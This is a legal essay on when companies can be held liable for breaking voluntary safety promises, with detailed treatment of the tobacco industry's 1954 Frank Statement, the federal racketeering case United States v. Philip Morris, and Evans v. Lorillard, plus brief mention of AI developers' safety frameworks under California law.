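# Legal Liability for Broken Voluntary Corporate Safety Promises

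## How a promise no law required can lead to liability

A voluntary safety promise is a company's public statement that it will do something for safety that no law requires. Companies in hazardous industries have made such promises for decades. In January 1954, US cigarette makers pledged in a newspaper advertisement, the Frank Statement, to put health first and aid research into smoking. Since 2023, AI companies have published commitments to test their most capable models for severe risks.

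Anyone who sues over a broken voluntary safety promise faces the objection that the company could lawfully have promised nothing, so it should not be worse off than a competitor that stayed silent. American law has no single answer to this objection because it has no single claim for breaking a safety promise. Plaintiffs must sue under fraud, negligence, consumer protection, securities or contract law, or find another statute that applies. These options differ considerably in who may sue and what they must prove.

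### No general duty to protect others

Most suits over physical injury are negligence suits. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court explained that the plaintiff must show that the defendant had a duty to use due care and breached it, and that the breach was the legal cause of the injury. A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable care not to harm someone, and a breach is a failure to take that care. Causation can be hard to prove when the breach is a failure to run a test, because the plaintiff has to show what the test would have found. Judges decide whether a duty exists, as a question of law, so a case can end on that point before a jury hears any evidence.

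People owe a duty of care in their own activities, but they generally have no duty to protect others from dangers they had no part in creating. The standard example is a bystander who fails to rescue a pedestrian and is not liable (Abraham and Kendrick, 2023, *Iowa Law Review*). Lawyers traditionally describe this as the difference between acting badly and failing to act, but the California Supreme Court now considers that wording imprecise. A driver who fails to brake, for example, has failed to act but is still liable. The court prefers to ask whether the defendant's conduct as a whole created a risk of harm. It explained that the no-duty rule has lasted because people should be free to choose whether to help a stranger, and because judges would struggle to set a standard for unselfish service or to handle cases where fifty people fail to attempt the same rescue.

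*Brown* shows how far the rule reaches. Three athletes whose coach had sexually abused them sued USA Taekwondo, the sport's governing body, and the US Olympic Committee, which oversaw it. The Committee had required governing bodies to adopt a programme against such abuse, and it knew that USA Taekwondo was late in doing so. A lower appeals court allowed the claim against USA Taekwondo because it registered and disciplined coaches and so could control the abuser. The court dismissed the claim against the Committee because, despite its power over USA Taekwondo, it had no special relationship with the coach or the athletes. The state's highest court affirmed, approving the lower court's method but not reviewing how that court had applied it.

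### When the company's own product does the harm

Unlike a bystander, a manufacturer has put a product into people's hands. It has a duty to design, make and market products free from defects, and a missing warning can itself be a defect. Under the test that the California Supreme Court restated in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026), a manufacturer is liable for failing to warn if it knew or had reason to know of a danger, had no reason to think users would recognise it, and did not take reasonable care to tell them. A company that knows of a hidden danger in its product must therefore disclose it, whether or not it has promised to, so it is less free to stay silent about safety than the puzzle suggests.

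But voluntary promises usually concern something beyond that duty, such as extra research or a safer successor product, where the manufacturer has much more freedom. The patients in *Gilead* had taken an HIV drug, TDF, and alleged that it damaged their kidneys, bones or teeth. They conceded that TDF was not defective, but claimed that Gilead had already invented a safer drug, TAF, and shelved it in 2004 to protect TDF's sales, delaying its release until 2015. Gilead denied this and said the early results had shown no clear advantage.

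The evidence available in 2004 included a 14-day trial with 30 subjects. The court doubted that a maker could be negligent over a product that had no defect, but it did not decide that question. It held that even if some broader duty existed, foreseeability and public policy ruled it out here, because nobody could reliably know before large trials that TAF was safer, and a duty to run those trials would distort research priorities. One justice dissented. The patients' negligence claim did not rest on any promise to them. A public pledge to finish the trials by a given date would have given them another argument, but it might not have succeeded.

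### What a promise changes

The classic case on liability for a voluntary safety service is *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955). In October 1951 a tug ran aground on Chandeleur Island, off the Gulf coast, and seawater spoiled about $62,660 worth of its barge's cargo. The owners blamed the Coast Guard for letting the island's lighthouse go dark. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the Coast Guard had no obligation to run a lighthouse there, but held that once it chose to run one and led sailors to rely on it, it had to take care to keep the light working and, if the light went out, to repair it or give warning. Four justices dissented, mainly over how far Congress had allowed suits against the government.

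A voluntary promise can lead to liability because people who count on protection can end up worse off when it fails than if nobody had offered it. A captain who expects a light steers by it and takes fewer other precautions. A company that made a promise differs from a competitor that stayed silent because of reliance, which means that someone acted or held back because they believed a statement or promise.

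Such cases fall under a general tort rule called negligent undertaking. *Cunningham v. Braum's Ice Cream*, a Kansas case, sets out the rule as stated in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American common law. A person who takes on a service, paid or unpaid, that he should recognise as necessary to protect someone else is liable for physical harm caused by his carelessness if it increased the risk of harm or if the harm resulted from the other person's reliance on the service. A companion rule, section 324A, covers physical harm to third parties. Under that rule, the defendant can also be liable if he took over a duty that someone else already owed to the third party.

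Courts tie this liability closely to the words of the promise. The Third Circuit's *Byers v. Finishing Systems, Inc.* (2026) arose from a fire in a paint-mixing room at a Pennsylvania army depot, which killed two workers and badly burned a third. The pump manufacturer had agreed to train staff in the "correct use, care and maintenance" of its equipment, and one of its employees had given a session lasting somewhere between half an hour and two hours. The session did not cover safety, and there was no evidence that the employee had mentioned anti-static clothing. The federal appeals court, applying Pennsylvania law, found that the manufacturer had no duty to do more. It had promised operating instruction, not general safety training, and its superior knowledge of the hazards did not expand that promise. The judges drew an analogy to a landlord who contracts for one security guard, whose tenants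 cannot rely on the protection of two.

This partly answers the worry that liability punishes companies for volunteering, since a company can limit its exposure by promising little. But it also gives companies a legal reason to keep their promises narrow or vague, which the public would not want.

### The legal routes

Unlike negligent undertaking, which covers protective work done badly, the other routes to liability mostly depend on what a company said. In fraud, the company misstates its own intentions. The California Supreme Court held in *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996) that a promise implies an intention to perform, so a promise made without that intention misstates a fact. Lazar had left a secure job in New York after senior executives of a Los Angeles company promised long-term employment. According to the complaint, the company was then planning a merger that would eliminate the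 position. It had refused to give Lazar a written contract, saying "our word is our bond". The court allowed the fraud claim to proceed and noted that such a claim does not depend on whether the promise is enforceable as a contract. This matters for safety promises because companies seldom put them into contracts with the people the promises are meant to protect.

Consumer-protection law focuses instead on how a promise is likely to affect consumers. The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer agency, set out its test for deception in a policy statement, FTC (1983). A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct. Materiality is easier to show than reliance because it concerns what would matter to buyers in general, not what influenced a particular plaintiff. The FTC presumes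 that express claims are material, and it treats claims that significantly involve health or safety the same way. Its examples of deception include failing to perform promised services. It generally does not pursue puffery, which is exaggerated praise that ordinary consumers do not take seriously.

Investors have a claim when a misleading statement distorts the price they pay for a company's shares. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a fuel-storage company that had not discussed a coming international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel. Its share price later fell 41 percent. The Court held unanimously that under the main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5(b), private investors cannot sue over a pure omission but can sue over a half-truth, a statement that leaves out facts needed to keep it from misleading.

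Contract law helps only those to whom the company owed the contractual promise. In *Moch v. Rensselaer Water* (New York, 1928), reproduced in Open Casebook's *Duty*, the court held that a member of the public could not sue a water company for breaching its contract with a city. Where there is no contract, promissory estoppel is a partial substitute. It allows a court to enforce a clear promise that someone foreseeably relied on to their detriment.

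Legislatures can also skip these requirements. California Senate Bill 53 (2025) requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it.

| Route | Who may sue | Intent | Reliance | Harm | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | The person deceived; the federal government under fraud and racketeering statutes | No intention to perform when promising | Required in a private suit, and must be reasonable | Loss resulting from the reliance | Damages, sometimes punitive; injunctions in some government suits |
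| Negligent undertaking | The person hurt | None; carelessness is enough | One way to win; increased risk is another | Physical harm | Damages |
| Consumer deception | The FTC; state officials and often consumers under state laws | Generally none | Not in an FTC case; state rules vary for consumers | No actual injury in an FTC case; consumers usually need a loss | An order to stop; money remedies vary by statute |
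| Investor claims | Buyers and sellers of the company's securities; federal regulators | Knowledge or recklessness in a Rule 10b-5 suit | Required of investors, though courts may presume it from the market price | Financial loss that the misstatement caused | Damages; penalties and injunctions in regulators' suits |
| Contract or promissory estoppel | The other party to the contract; for estoppel, the person who relied | None | Required for estoppel only | Loss of the promised benefit, or the cost of relying | Damages; occasionally an order to perform |
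| Statute enforcing a company's own policy (California's AI law) | The state Attorney General only | None for failing to follow the framework | None | None | A civil penalty |

The FTC does not have to prove actual injury, according to an advertising-law outline from the ANA (2025), the advertisers' trade association. The California penalty can reach $1 million per violation under section 22757.15 of the state's Business and Professions Code (2026).

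### Insincere, broken and withdrawn promises

Different claims arise when a company makes a promise it does not mean, makes one sincerely but later fails to keep it, or openly withdraws one. People tend to call all three "breaking a promise".

A hypothetical manufacturer of gas heaters announces that an independent laboratory will test a sample of its heaters for carbon monoxide leaks every year. No law requires the tests. Some years later, a heater leaks and poisons a family. If the heater was defective, the family can bring an ordinary product claim and may not need the promise. The promise matters most when the product claim fails, or when the plaintiffs are buyers, investors or officials with no physical injury.

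Suppose first that the promise was **insincere**. The directors had already rejected the laboratory's fee when they approved the announcement, and they never looked for another laboratory. This is promissory fraud if a buyer can show that the promise influenced the purchase and that a loss followed. California's standard jury instruction, CACI No. 1902, *False Promise* (2003), also requires that the company intended the buyer to rely on the promise and did not perform it. Proving a past state of mind is the hard part, since a missed test could result from bad faith or from a budget cut two years later. A litigation guide in the Daily Journal, *The promise is the lie*, suggests looking for conduct or statements that contradict the promise, or evidence that the promisor knew it could not be performed. Its example is a company chairman who promised a finder's fee while allegedly knowing that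 directors under the chairman's control would block it.

Now suppose the company meant what it said, ran the tests for three years, and then let them lapse. The company has **broken** its promise, but its original announcement was not fraudulent. The family could try a claim for negligent undertaking. They would have to show that a yearly test of a sample would probably have caught the fault, and also either that the lapse increased their risk or that someone relied on the tests, such as a landlord who cancelled the building's own inspections because of them. Increased risk would be difficult to show because the untested heater is no more dangerous than if the company had never promised anything, so the claim may depend on reliance. Courts have also not settled whether a promise alone counts as an undertaking when a company never begins the promised work.

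If the boxes still say "independently tested every year" after the tests have stopped, the legal problem is simpler because the company is making a false statement about the present. The FTC could challenge the statement as deceptive without proving that anyone at the company meant to mislead. It could also ask a federal court for an injunction (Fair, 2019). Repeating the claim in an annual report could expose the company to claims from investors too, if the tests mattered to the share price and the executives knew the tests had stopped.

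Finally, suppose the company **withdrew** the promise, announcing in March that it would stop the tests from the next model year and removing the claim from its boxes. Later buyers would struggle to argue that the old promise misled them. The lighthouse reasoning supports this conclusion, since the Coast Guard's duty after a failure was to repair the light or give warning, and a clear announcement is a warning. But the announcement has to reach the people who were relying on the promise, and a company that drops the tests without telling anyone has broken its promise.

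Customers who bought before a company withdrew its promise have a stronger case. A housing association that paid extra for heaters with five years of promised tests might sue in contract, or argue promissory estoppel if the promise was outside the contract. Even if the company gave notice in year three that it would stop testing, that would not necessarily defeat either claim. California's AI law also leaves room for a large developer to withdraw a promise by changing its framework, but the developer must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

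## United States v. Philip Morris: the tobacco research promise as fraud

In August 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler found that the largest US cigarette makers had run a racketeering enterprise to deceive smokers. The enterprise dated from December 1953, when the companies met to plan what became the Frank Statement. The case is probably the fullest test in an American court of whether a voluntary safety promise was fraud. But the research promise played a smaller part in the judgment than its fame suggests, which matters to anyone using the case as a model.

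### The Frank Statement

In late 1953 the press was reporting that mice developed tumours after researchers painted them with cigarette tar. That December the presidents of Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard and American Tobacco met to plan a response, and they jointly hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. The D.C. Circuit's appeal ruling, *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009), quotes the firm's planning memorandum. According to the memorandum, the companies had agreed not to seek an advantage by suggesting that their own cigarettes were less risky than their rivals', whether by claiming that a filter, toasting or "extra length in the butt" made a brand less likely to cause "you-know-what".

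On January 4, 1954, the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. They disputed the research linking smoking to lung cancer and said they believed their products were not injurious to health. They also accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and pledged "aid and assistance to the research effort into all phases of tobacco use and ...". They promised to set up a joint body for this purpose, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, led by "a scientist of unimpeachable integrity and national repute", with an advisory board of scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry".

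These sentences carry very different legal weight. A court would probably treat the statement that health is paramount as puffery if it stood alone, because nobody can say exactly when a company has broken it. The research pledge is more definite because it promises money, a named body, a qualified director and outside advisers.

The pledge was easy to keep if read literally. The companies set up the committee, which they renamed the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR) in 1964. They hired a well-known geneticist, Clarence Cook Little, as its scientific director, appointed the advisory board and paid for research for more than four decades. Because the promised research took place, the government had to argue that the companies never meant it to do what a smoker would have expected, which was to find out honestly whether cigarettes caused disease.

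### The lawsuit and what the government had to prove

On September 22, 1999, the Justice Department sued nine tobacco companies and two trade organisations, CTR and the Tobacco Institute, which handled much of the industry's publicity. The government initially sought court orders and, in two of its four counts, repayment of some of what it had spent on medical care. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies* page, Kessler dismissed those two counts in September 2000 and let two racketeering counts proceed. In 2002 she refused the defendants' demand for a jury, which meant she would decide the facts herself and explain them in writing. That is why so much detail about the research programme is on record.

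The trial opened in September 2004 and lasted nine months. Kessler heard 84 witnesses in person, read written testimony from 162 and admitted almost 14,000 exhibits. Shortly before the trial, she had fined Philip Morris $2.75 million because eleven of its executives and officers had violated an order to preserve documents.

The racketeering counts rested on RICO, a statute Congress passed in 1970 mainly to fight organised crime. RICO makes it unlawful for a person associated with an enterprise to conduct its affairs through a "pattern of racketeering activity", and a separate clause covers conspiring to do so. A pattern requires at least two acts from a list of crimes that includes mail fraud and wire fraud. The enterprise does not have to be a company, and in this case it was an informal grouping of the manufacturers, their trade bodies and their agents. Kessler found that its common purpose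 was to obtain the proceeds of cigarette sales by defrauding smokers. The defendants objected that corporations cannot belong to such an enterprise, but the appeals court replied that every federal circuit to consider the point had held that they can.

Mail fraud requires a scheme to defraud and a mailing that furthers it. Wire fraud is the same offence committed by telephone, broadcast or other wire transmission. The deception must be material, and the defendant must have a specific intent to defraud. The mailing itself can be innocent. If companies are running a scheme to deceive smokers, an accurate letter arranging payment for part of it counts as a separate offence. The government identified 148 such racketeering acts, and Kessler listed 108 as proved.

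An insincere promise can be part of such a scheme because it misstates the speaker's present intention, the reason given in *Lazar*, the California case about promised employment. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this for mail fraud in *Durland v. United States* (1896), where the defendant had sold bonds on terms he allegedly never meant to honour. Congress later added the word "promises" to the statute.

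Each time a company repeats a pledge, it makes a new statement about its intentions. A cigarette maker that had given up on honest research by 1970 but told the public then that it still supported such research would have made a false statement, even if its 1954 advertisement was sincere. The government therefore did not need to prove that the company presidents were insincere in January 1954, although doing so would have helped its case.

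The government could prove fraud without finding a smoker who had read the Frank Statement, believed it and fallen ill. A private fraud plaintiff must prove reliance and loss, but the D.C. Circuit explained that the mail and wire fraud statutes "punish the scheme, not its success", so a scheme is still an offence even if it deceives nobody. RICO also allows the Attorney General to seek court orders preventing future violations without showing that the government was injured. Private parties seeking damages must sue under a different part of the statute.

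The government could rely on decades of conduct without tracing its effect on any individual smoker, but in return it could obtain only orders that prevent future violations. Because of that limit, it later failed to get most of what it asked for.

### What Kessler found about the research

Kessler's opinion in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006) is 1,682 pages long, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. The opinion's table of contents places CTR in a chapter on how the companies created and ran their enterprise, and the false statements about smoking in a later chapter. The CTR material covers its research separately from its public relations work. A further group of projects follows under the heading "Joint Research Activity Directed by Defendants' Executives and Lawyers".

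That group included what the industry called CTR special projects. According to the D.C. Circuit's summary of the trial evidence, these projects were meant to produce favourable results and witnesses for use in litigation and to support the industry's public statements. SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research*, a wiki article, adds that corporate lawyers handled the special project grants, which bypassed the Scientific Advisory Board, and that results against the industry's interest never appeared. A wiki is weaker evidence than a court's findings, but the account is consistent with Kessler's headings, which include the lawyers' involvement in special projects and "Lawyers' Special Accounts".

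This is difficult to reconcile with a promise of disinterested science. An independent board would presumably choose projects for what they might reveal, rather than to support a case, as a lawyer preparing for trial does. A defendant can properly pay for expert evidence, but the lawyers' projects ran through the same organisation as the advisory board that the companies had told smokers about.

The racketeering acts included letters about funding the special projects. Philip Morris, Reynolds, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard, American, Liggett and CTR committed three of these acts. Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris, committed four more by trying to coordinate the companies' public positions and fund CTR projects that would support them. Altria objected that lawyers had drafted and sent its letters. The appeals court answered that a mailing does not have to be fraudulent, and that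 the intent that matters is that of whoever caused the mailing. Some of the research spending that the companies offered as proof of keeping their promise was therefore a means of carrying out the fraud.

The public relations firm Hill & Knowlton had recommended putting the word "research" in the committee's name to give its statements more credence. According to the appeals court, CTR and the Tobacco Institute later ran the companies' joint publicity through false and misleading press releases and publications, and trained industry representatives to deliver a coordinated message.

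For more than forty years, the companies said that the link between smoking and disease was an open question that needed more research. Kessler's opinion separately discusses CTR's annual reports, newsletters and press releases. The industry kept its research pledge before the public more by repeating this message in such publications than by reprinting the 1954 advertisement. The pledge and the claim that the question was open reinforced each other, because a smoker who hears that independent scientists are still working on the question has a reason to keep smoking until they finish.

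The old wording also resurfaced in a letter, quoted by SourceWatch, in which the chairman of the Tobacco Institute told a British counterpart that health was "paramount to every other consideration". In the same sentence, the chairman then argued against "making radical changes in tobacco products".

### The evidence of intent

Kessler had to infer the companies' intent, since executives rarely write down plans to deceive the public, though a few came close. William Kloepfer, the Tobacco Institute's head of public relations, warned its president that the industry's basic position left the companies open to the accusation of making "false or misleading statements" to sell cigarettes. In 1971 the president of Philip Morris, Joseph Cullman, denied in a television interview that cigarettes endangered pregnant women or their infants, although the company's head of research had told him otherwise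 two years earlier.

A 1977 document bears directly on the research pledge. In it, Philip Morris lawyer Alexander Holtzman warned Cullman that a project jointly sponsored by several of the companies had concluded that exposure to cigarette smoke causes emphysema. The industry had paid for research that produced the kind of answer the public was supposedly waiting for, but the companies continued to treat the harm from smoking as unproven.

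SourceWatch also quotes Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, calling CTR the "best and cheapest insurance the tobacco industry can buy". The remark suggests that at least one senior lawyer valued CTR for protecting the companies. It does not establish that this was the companies' plan in 1954, and honest research could also protect a company legally.

This evidence is generally much stronger on what executives knew about disease than on what they intended CTR to do. Their intent has to be inferred from their knowledge, but the inference is reasonable. If they already accepted that smoking caused disease, they could not sincerely have offered research as the way to settle the question.

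### Where the promise sits in the judgment

The government had presented the research pledge as a fraud in its own right. The defendants' brief refers to it as the "Myth of Independent Research" subscheme and deals with it before any of the others. But the list of what Kessler found, as the D.C. Circuit reports it, has seven parts, and a false promise of research is not one of them. The companies had falsely denied that:

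- smoking harms health;
- nicotine and smoking are addictive;
- they designed cigarettes to sustain addiction;
- they marketed to young people;
- secondhand smoke causes disease.

The tobacco companies had also falsely presented "light" and low-tar cigarettes as less risky and suppressed documents and research to keep the truth from the public and limit their liability.

The research pledge is relevant to the findings on denials of harm and suppression of research, but it has little to do with the other findings, which rested on separate evidence. On light cigarettes, for example, the companies' internal studies had shown that smokers unconsciously puff harder to get their usual nicotine, and so inhale more tar than the advertised figures suggest. The companies would have faced liability for that marketing even if they had never promised any research.

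Kessler found that the enterprise had made "false and fraudulent statements, representations, and promises". That wording is close to the mail fraud statute's, so the word "promises" is weak evidence that she considered the research promise a fraud in itself. The safest description is that the research promise helped the fraud to work, but that Kessler did not hold it to be a complete fraud on its own.

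Kessler also rejected one allegation that is close to a safety promise. She concluded that the government had not proved that the companies deliberately chose not to use or sell feasible designs that would have made cigarettes less hazardous. The allegation failed even against companies that had called health their paramount concern. The result resembles *Gilead*, where patients complained that a manufacturer had held back a safer drug.

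### The defence that the companies kept their word

The companies had a stronger answer on the research pledge than on most other subjects. In the headings of Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), the defendants argued that the pledges were not false when made, that the companies fulfilled them over the decades of CTR's existence, and that nobody designed them to cheat consumers out of money or property. They also argued that the pledges were not material to anyone's decision to buy cigarettes, and that the government was trying to turn tort claims into mail fraud.

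Kessler's opinion lends some support to the claim of sincerity. She wrote in one heading that the evidence against smoking grew between 1953 and 1964 "although no consensus had yet been reached", and she dated the consensus to the Surgeon General's report of 1964. So an executive in January 1954 could honestly have doubted that cigarettes caused cancer and wanted scientists to investigate.

The companies' record of performance also helps them. They paid for research for forty years after making the pledge, which people who do not intend to keep a promise seldom do. They had also promised only to aid research, not to accept its results, to stop selling cigarettes if the results were bad, or to refrain from commissioning other studies for their lawyers. A court that read the pledge as strictly as the Third Circuit read the pump manufacturer's training promise in *Byers* might well have found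 no breach.

The objection about tort claims matters most for other industries. Companies often carry out safety programmes badly, and tort law limits who can sue them and for what. If the government could describe every disappointing programme as a scheme to defraud, those limits would have little effect.

The government could rebut the companies' claim that their promise was sincere by pointing to what they were doing at the same time. Kessler found that they had internally recognised the growing evidence of harm before 1964, and that their joint campaign to deny a link with disease began in the 1950s, even though they recognised one in their own documents. The government could also use the special projects and the suppressed research to rebut the claim that they had kept the promise. Fraud law may also cover a promise kept only in the literal sense, because the D.C. Circuit held that a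 partly true statement can be fraudulent if the speaker intends it to mislead. The court was discussing the companies' statements about addiction, but the same reasoning would cover a truthful announcement that an industry is funding research, if the speaker means the public to believe that the industry does not yet know the answer.

The intent requirement prevents most tort claims from qualifying as fraud. A company that runs its research programme carelessly, or spends too little on it, has not committed fraud unless somebody meant to deceive.

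These answers are convincing for the 1970s, when the internal documents most plainly contradict the public statements, but less so for January 1954 taken alone. That is presumably why the defendants insisted that the court judge each alleged scheme separately. The government would then have had to prove that the research pledge itself was deliberately false, material and connected to a mailing. Kessler found a single overarching scheme, so the government only had to prove that scheme.

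### The 2009 appeal

Every defendant except Liggett appealed. On May 22, 2009 three judges of the D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld most of the decision.

The hardest legal issue was whose intent counts as a corporation's intent. Kessler had at times suggested that a company could have a "collective" intent, built from what different employees knew, even if no single person meant to deceive. The appeals judges doubted that theory. They thought a court must look at the intent of the officers or employees who made, ordered or approved the statement. They still upheld Kessler's finding of intent because she had also relied on this narrower basis. She had called it "absurd to believe" that such senior people did not know their statements were false.

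The judges then said that a court may infer intent when a company's research establishes a fact, internal memoranda acknowledge it, and a senior official publicly states the opposite, even if the memoranda never reached that official. Reckless disregard for the truth is also enough to show intent.

The pattern works well for claims about facts, such as whether nicotine is addictive. It is harder to apply to a promise, because research results do not show what an executive intends to do next year. A prosecutor would need equivalent evidence from planning documents, such as budgets that leave out the promised work or memoranda that describe the programme as publicity, followed by an executive's public assurance that the work is going ahead.

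The defendants argued that their denials were immaterial because everyone knew smoking was dangerous, so nobody would have believed the denials. The judges replied that a statement is material if a reasonable person would consider its subject important in deciding whether to buy, even if that person would not have believed the statement. They readily found that disease and addiction matter to smokers, and they listed the concealment of scientific research alongside those two subjects. This is the closest the ruling comes to holding that the quality of a company's safety research is material to its customers.

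The companies also argued that the First Amendment protected their statements as contributions to a public debate, and that the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine protected some of them as attempts to influence legislation. The judges held that neither protection covers deliberate falsehood. The finding of intent therefore mattered to this defense as well as to the fraud claim, because the court accepted that the companies would have had a better argument if their false statements had not been deliberate. Kessler had excluded six alleged racketeering acts that consisted of testimony to Congress, and the appeals court saw no need to decide whether she was right to do so.

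R.J. Reynolds (2010) objected in a petition to the U.S. Supreme Court that the courts had, "for the first time ever", extended the fraud statutes to opinions on public policy, without finding that any individual agent had specifically intended to defraud. The objection about opinions deserves some sympathy, because a company that fears a fraud suit may stop taking part in real scientific disputes. The objection about individuals is weaker, because the D.C. Circuit had identified executives by name and described what they knew. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2010, which does not mean that the justices agreed with the ruling.

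The appeals court undid parts of Kessler's judgment. It sent back questions about the companies' subsidiaries, a holding company that had replaced Brown & Williamson, the use of words such as "light" overseas, and displays in shops. It also vacated the judgment against the Tobacco Institute and CTR, the organisation the companies had created to carry out their research promise, and ordered that both be dismissed from the case. Both were being wound up under the 1998 settlement between the companies and most of the states, so neither could break the law again and the case against them was moot.

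### Liggett and the limits of the remedy

Kessler issued no order against Liggett, one of the smaller manufacturers, because she found that it had withdrawn from the conspiracy. Liggett had taken part in the letters about special projects, but it had since admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, restricted its advertising, put disclosures on its packs and cooperated with the federal government and the states in their cases against the other companies. This is a useful precedent for a company that has made a misleading promise, because telling the truth later can remove the grounds for an order about its future conduct, even though it does not erase the earlier fraud.

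The remedies depended almost entirely on the distinction between past and future conduct. The government asked the court to make the companies hand over $280 billion in past profits, a remedy called disgorgement. In 2005, during the trial, the D.C. Circuit ruled that RICO did not allow this, because the statute lets a court "prevent and restrain" violations, while disgorgement is based on how much a defendant gained in the past, whether or not it is likely to offend again.

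Kessler refused to make the companies pay for a national programme to help smokers quit, on similar grounds, and the appeals court agreed. The government had argued that every sale to a person addicted through fraud was a continuing effect of that fraud. The judges accepted that past fraud might have such effects, but said that selling cigarettes to an addicted smoker is not a RICO violation. They also rejected the argument that shrinking the market would give the companies less reason to lie, because almost any punishment could be justified that way.

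Kessler could order remedies only if she found that further violations were reasonably likely. The companies pointed to the 1998 settlement, which already banned misrepresentations about health and required them to dissolve their joint research bodies, including the Center for Indoor Air Research. They had created the center to fund studies of secondhand smoke that would appear independent. Two days after signing the settlement, Lorillard's general counsel wrote to other companies about a plan to reinstate the center. In 2000 Philip Morris started a research programme with the same offices, telephone numbers and board as the center. Kessler concluded that the settlement was not enough to prevent further violations.

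Judge Kessler ordered the companies to stop making false statements about cigarettes, to drop descriptions such as "light" and "low tar", and to open their litigation documents to the public. She also barred them from reviving the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR) in any form, and did not order them to carry out the research they had promised in 1954. Given the companies' conduct over the previous fifty years, a court that wanted to protect smokers had good reason to ban an industry research body rather than try to reform it.

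The companies also had to publish corrective statements. Kessler's later *Memorandum Opinion* for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia lists the five required topics: the health effects of smoking, addiction, low-tar cigarettes, the manipulation of nicotine delivery, and secondhand smoke. The research pledge was not among them, so the companies never had to tell the public what CTR had been doing.

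The wording of the corrective advertisements took years to settle. Kessler wanted them to state that the companies had "deliberately deceived the American public". The D.C. Circuit rejected that language in May 2015, according to *United States v. Philip Morris USA* by the Washington Legal Foundation, which had filed a brief against it. Admitting past deception does little to prevent future false statements. According to Justia's summary, *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2017), the same court approved milder introductions in 2017, reasoning that companies would find it harder to mislead people about cigarettes if they also had to tell the truth about them.

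The statements ran in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, one of the health organisations that had joined the case, they appeared on company websites and cigarette packs in 2018. The signs in shops went up in July 2023, almost seventy years after the Frank Statement and seventeen years after Kessler's ruling, and had to stay up for 21 months.

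### How far the ruling reaches other promises

The case does not support the idea that breaking a safety promise is fraud in itself. Courts can be strict about this. In 2016 another federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, threw out a penalty of more than $1.2 billion against Bank of America over mortgages sold by Countrywide, a lender the bank had bought. Countrywide had promised in its contracts to supply good-quality loans, and the government had evidence that it knowingly supplied bad ones. The court held that this was not fraud, because the government had not proved that anyone intended to break the promise when Countrywide made it.

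A company may sincerely promise safety research and then cancel it to save money. The tobacco ruling becomes relevant if the company keeps telling the public that the research continues, or uses the programme to spread doubt about a danger that its own scientists have confirmed.

Spending real money on a promised programme is not a complete defence to fraud. This is the case's most important lesson for voluntary promises, though the court never stated it as a separate rule. For example, a company could still be liable if it published a safety programme with a budget, a director and an outside board, but let its lawyers decide which results the public could see.

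Such a case would usually be difficult to prove. The government had fifty years of internal documents and enough staff to review them, but it still had to rely on inference to connect the research programme to an intent to deceive. A younger industry will have a shorter record, and its executives may be more careful about what they write down.

Kessler also did not have to decide whether the companies owed anything to an individual smoker who had trusted the Frank Statement. None of the remedies compensated smokers, and a smoker who sued for negligence over the same advertisement would first have to show that the pledge had created a duty of care.

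## Evans v. Lorillard: the same promise creates no duty of care

Marie Evans smoked Lorillard's Newport cigarettes from the age of 13 and died of lung cancer at 54. Her son Willie sued, arguing among other things that Lorillard had taken on a duty to smokers when it joined the Frank Statement and had then performed that duty carelessly. A jury agreed, but in *Evans v. Lorillard Tobacco Co.* (2013), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court reversed the jury on this point and held that the pledge had created no duty of care.

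### When a volunteer owes care

The claim rested on section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the negligent-undertaking rule that the Kansas court set out in *Cunningham v. Braum's Ice Cream*. Under this rule, someone who undertakes to protect another person can be liable for physical harm if they fail to use reasonable care and either that failure increased the risk of harm or the person was harmed because they relied on the undertaking.

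Section 42 of the Restatement (Third) restates the rule and requires that the defendant know, or have reason to know, that the service will reduce the risk of physical harm. Bittakis (2015) discusses this element in an article on whether an electrician who carelessly performs a contract owes the customer a duty in tort. Section 42 also explicitly measures increased risk against the risk the person would have faced if nobody had undertaken anything.

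That baseline defeats many claims. TCJL describes a Texas case about a facility that tried and failed to clear its pavements during a snowfall. The appeals court reasoned that the facility had not made the ice worse, so its failure had not increased the risk. The plaintiff could not show reliance either, because the facility had admitted that it was not keeping up. According to Texas Worker, the court held that nobody can reasonably rely on a promise to do one's best if it comes with a warning that the effort may be futile.

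A smoker suing over the research pledge faces the same difficulty. The cigarettes were equally dangerous whether or not Lorillard had promised to study them, so the smoker would probably have to prove reliance.

Courts disagree about whether a promise alone is an undertaking or whether the defendant must have started the work. The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, expressed no opinion on the point when it wrote section 323. A dissenting judge in *Texas Drydock, Inc. v. Davis* acknowledged both points but thought that Texas law required an "affirmative course of action", which a mere promise is not.

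The argument for requiring that the defendant has begun to perform is that contract law usually refuses to enforce a promise made for nothing in return, and courts should not use tort law to get around that rule. Performance also shows what the defendant took on. The plaintiff's lawyer in a pharmacy case, quoted in *Proper Scope Of Duty To Warn Before Court*, cited a 1907 Massachusetts ruling about a man injured while railway staff were taking him off a train. The lawyer said the railway did not have to help him off, but once its staff did so they had to be careful. The argument against the requirement is that someone who relies on a promise and gives up other protection is no better off if the promisor never starts than if the promisor starts and does the job badly.

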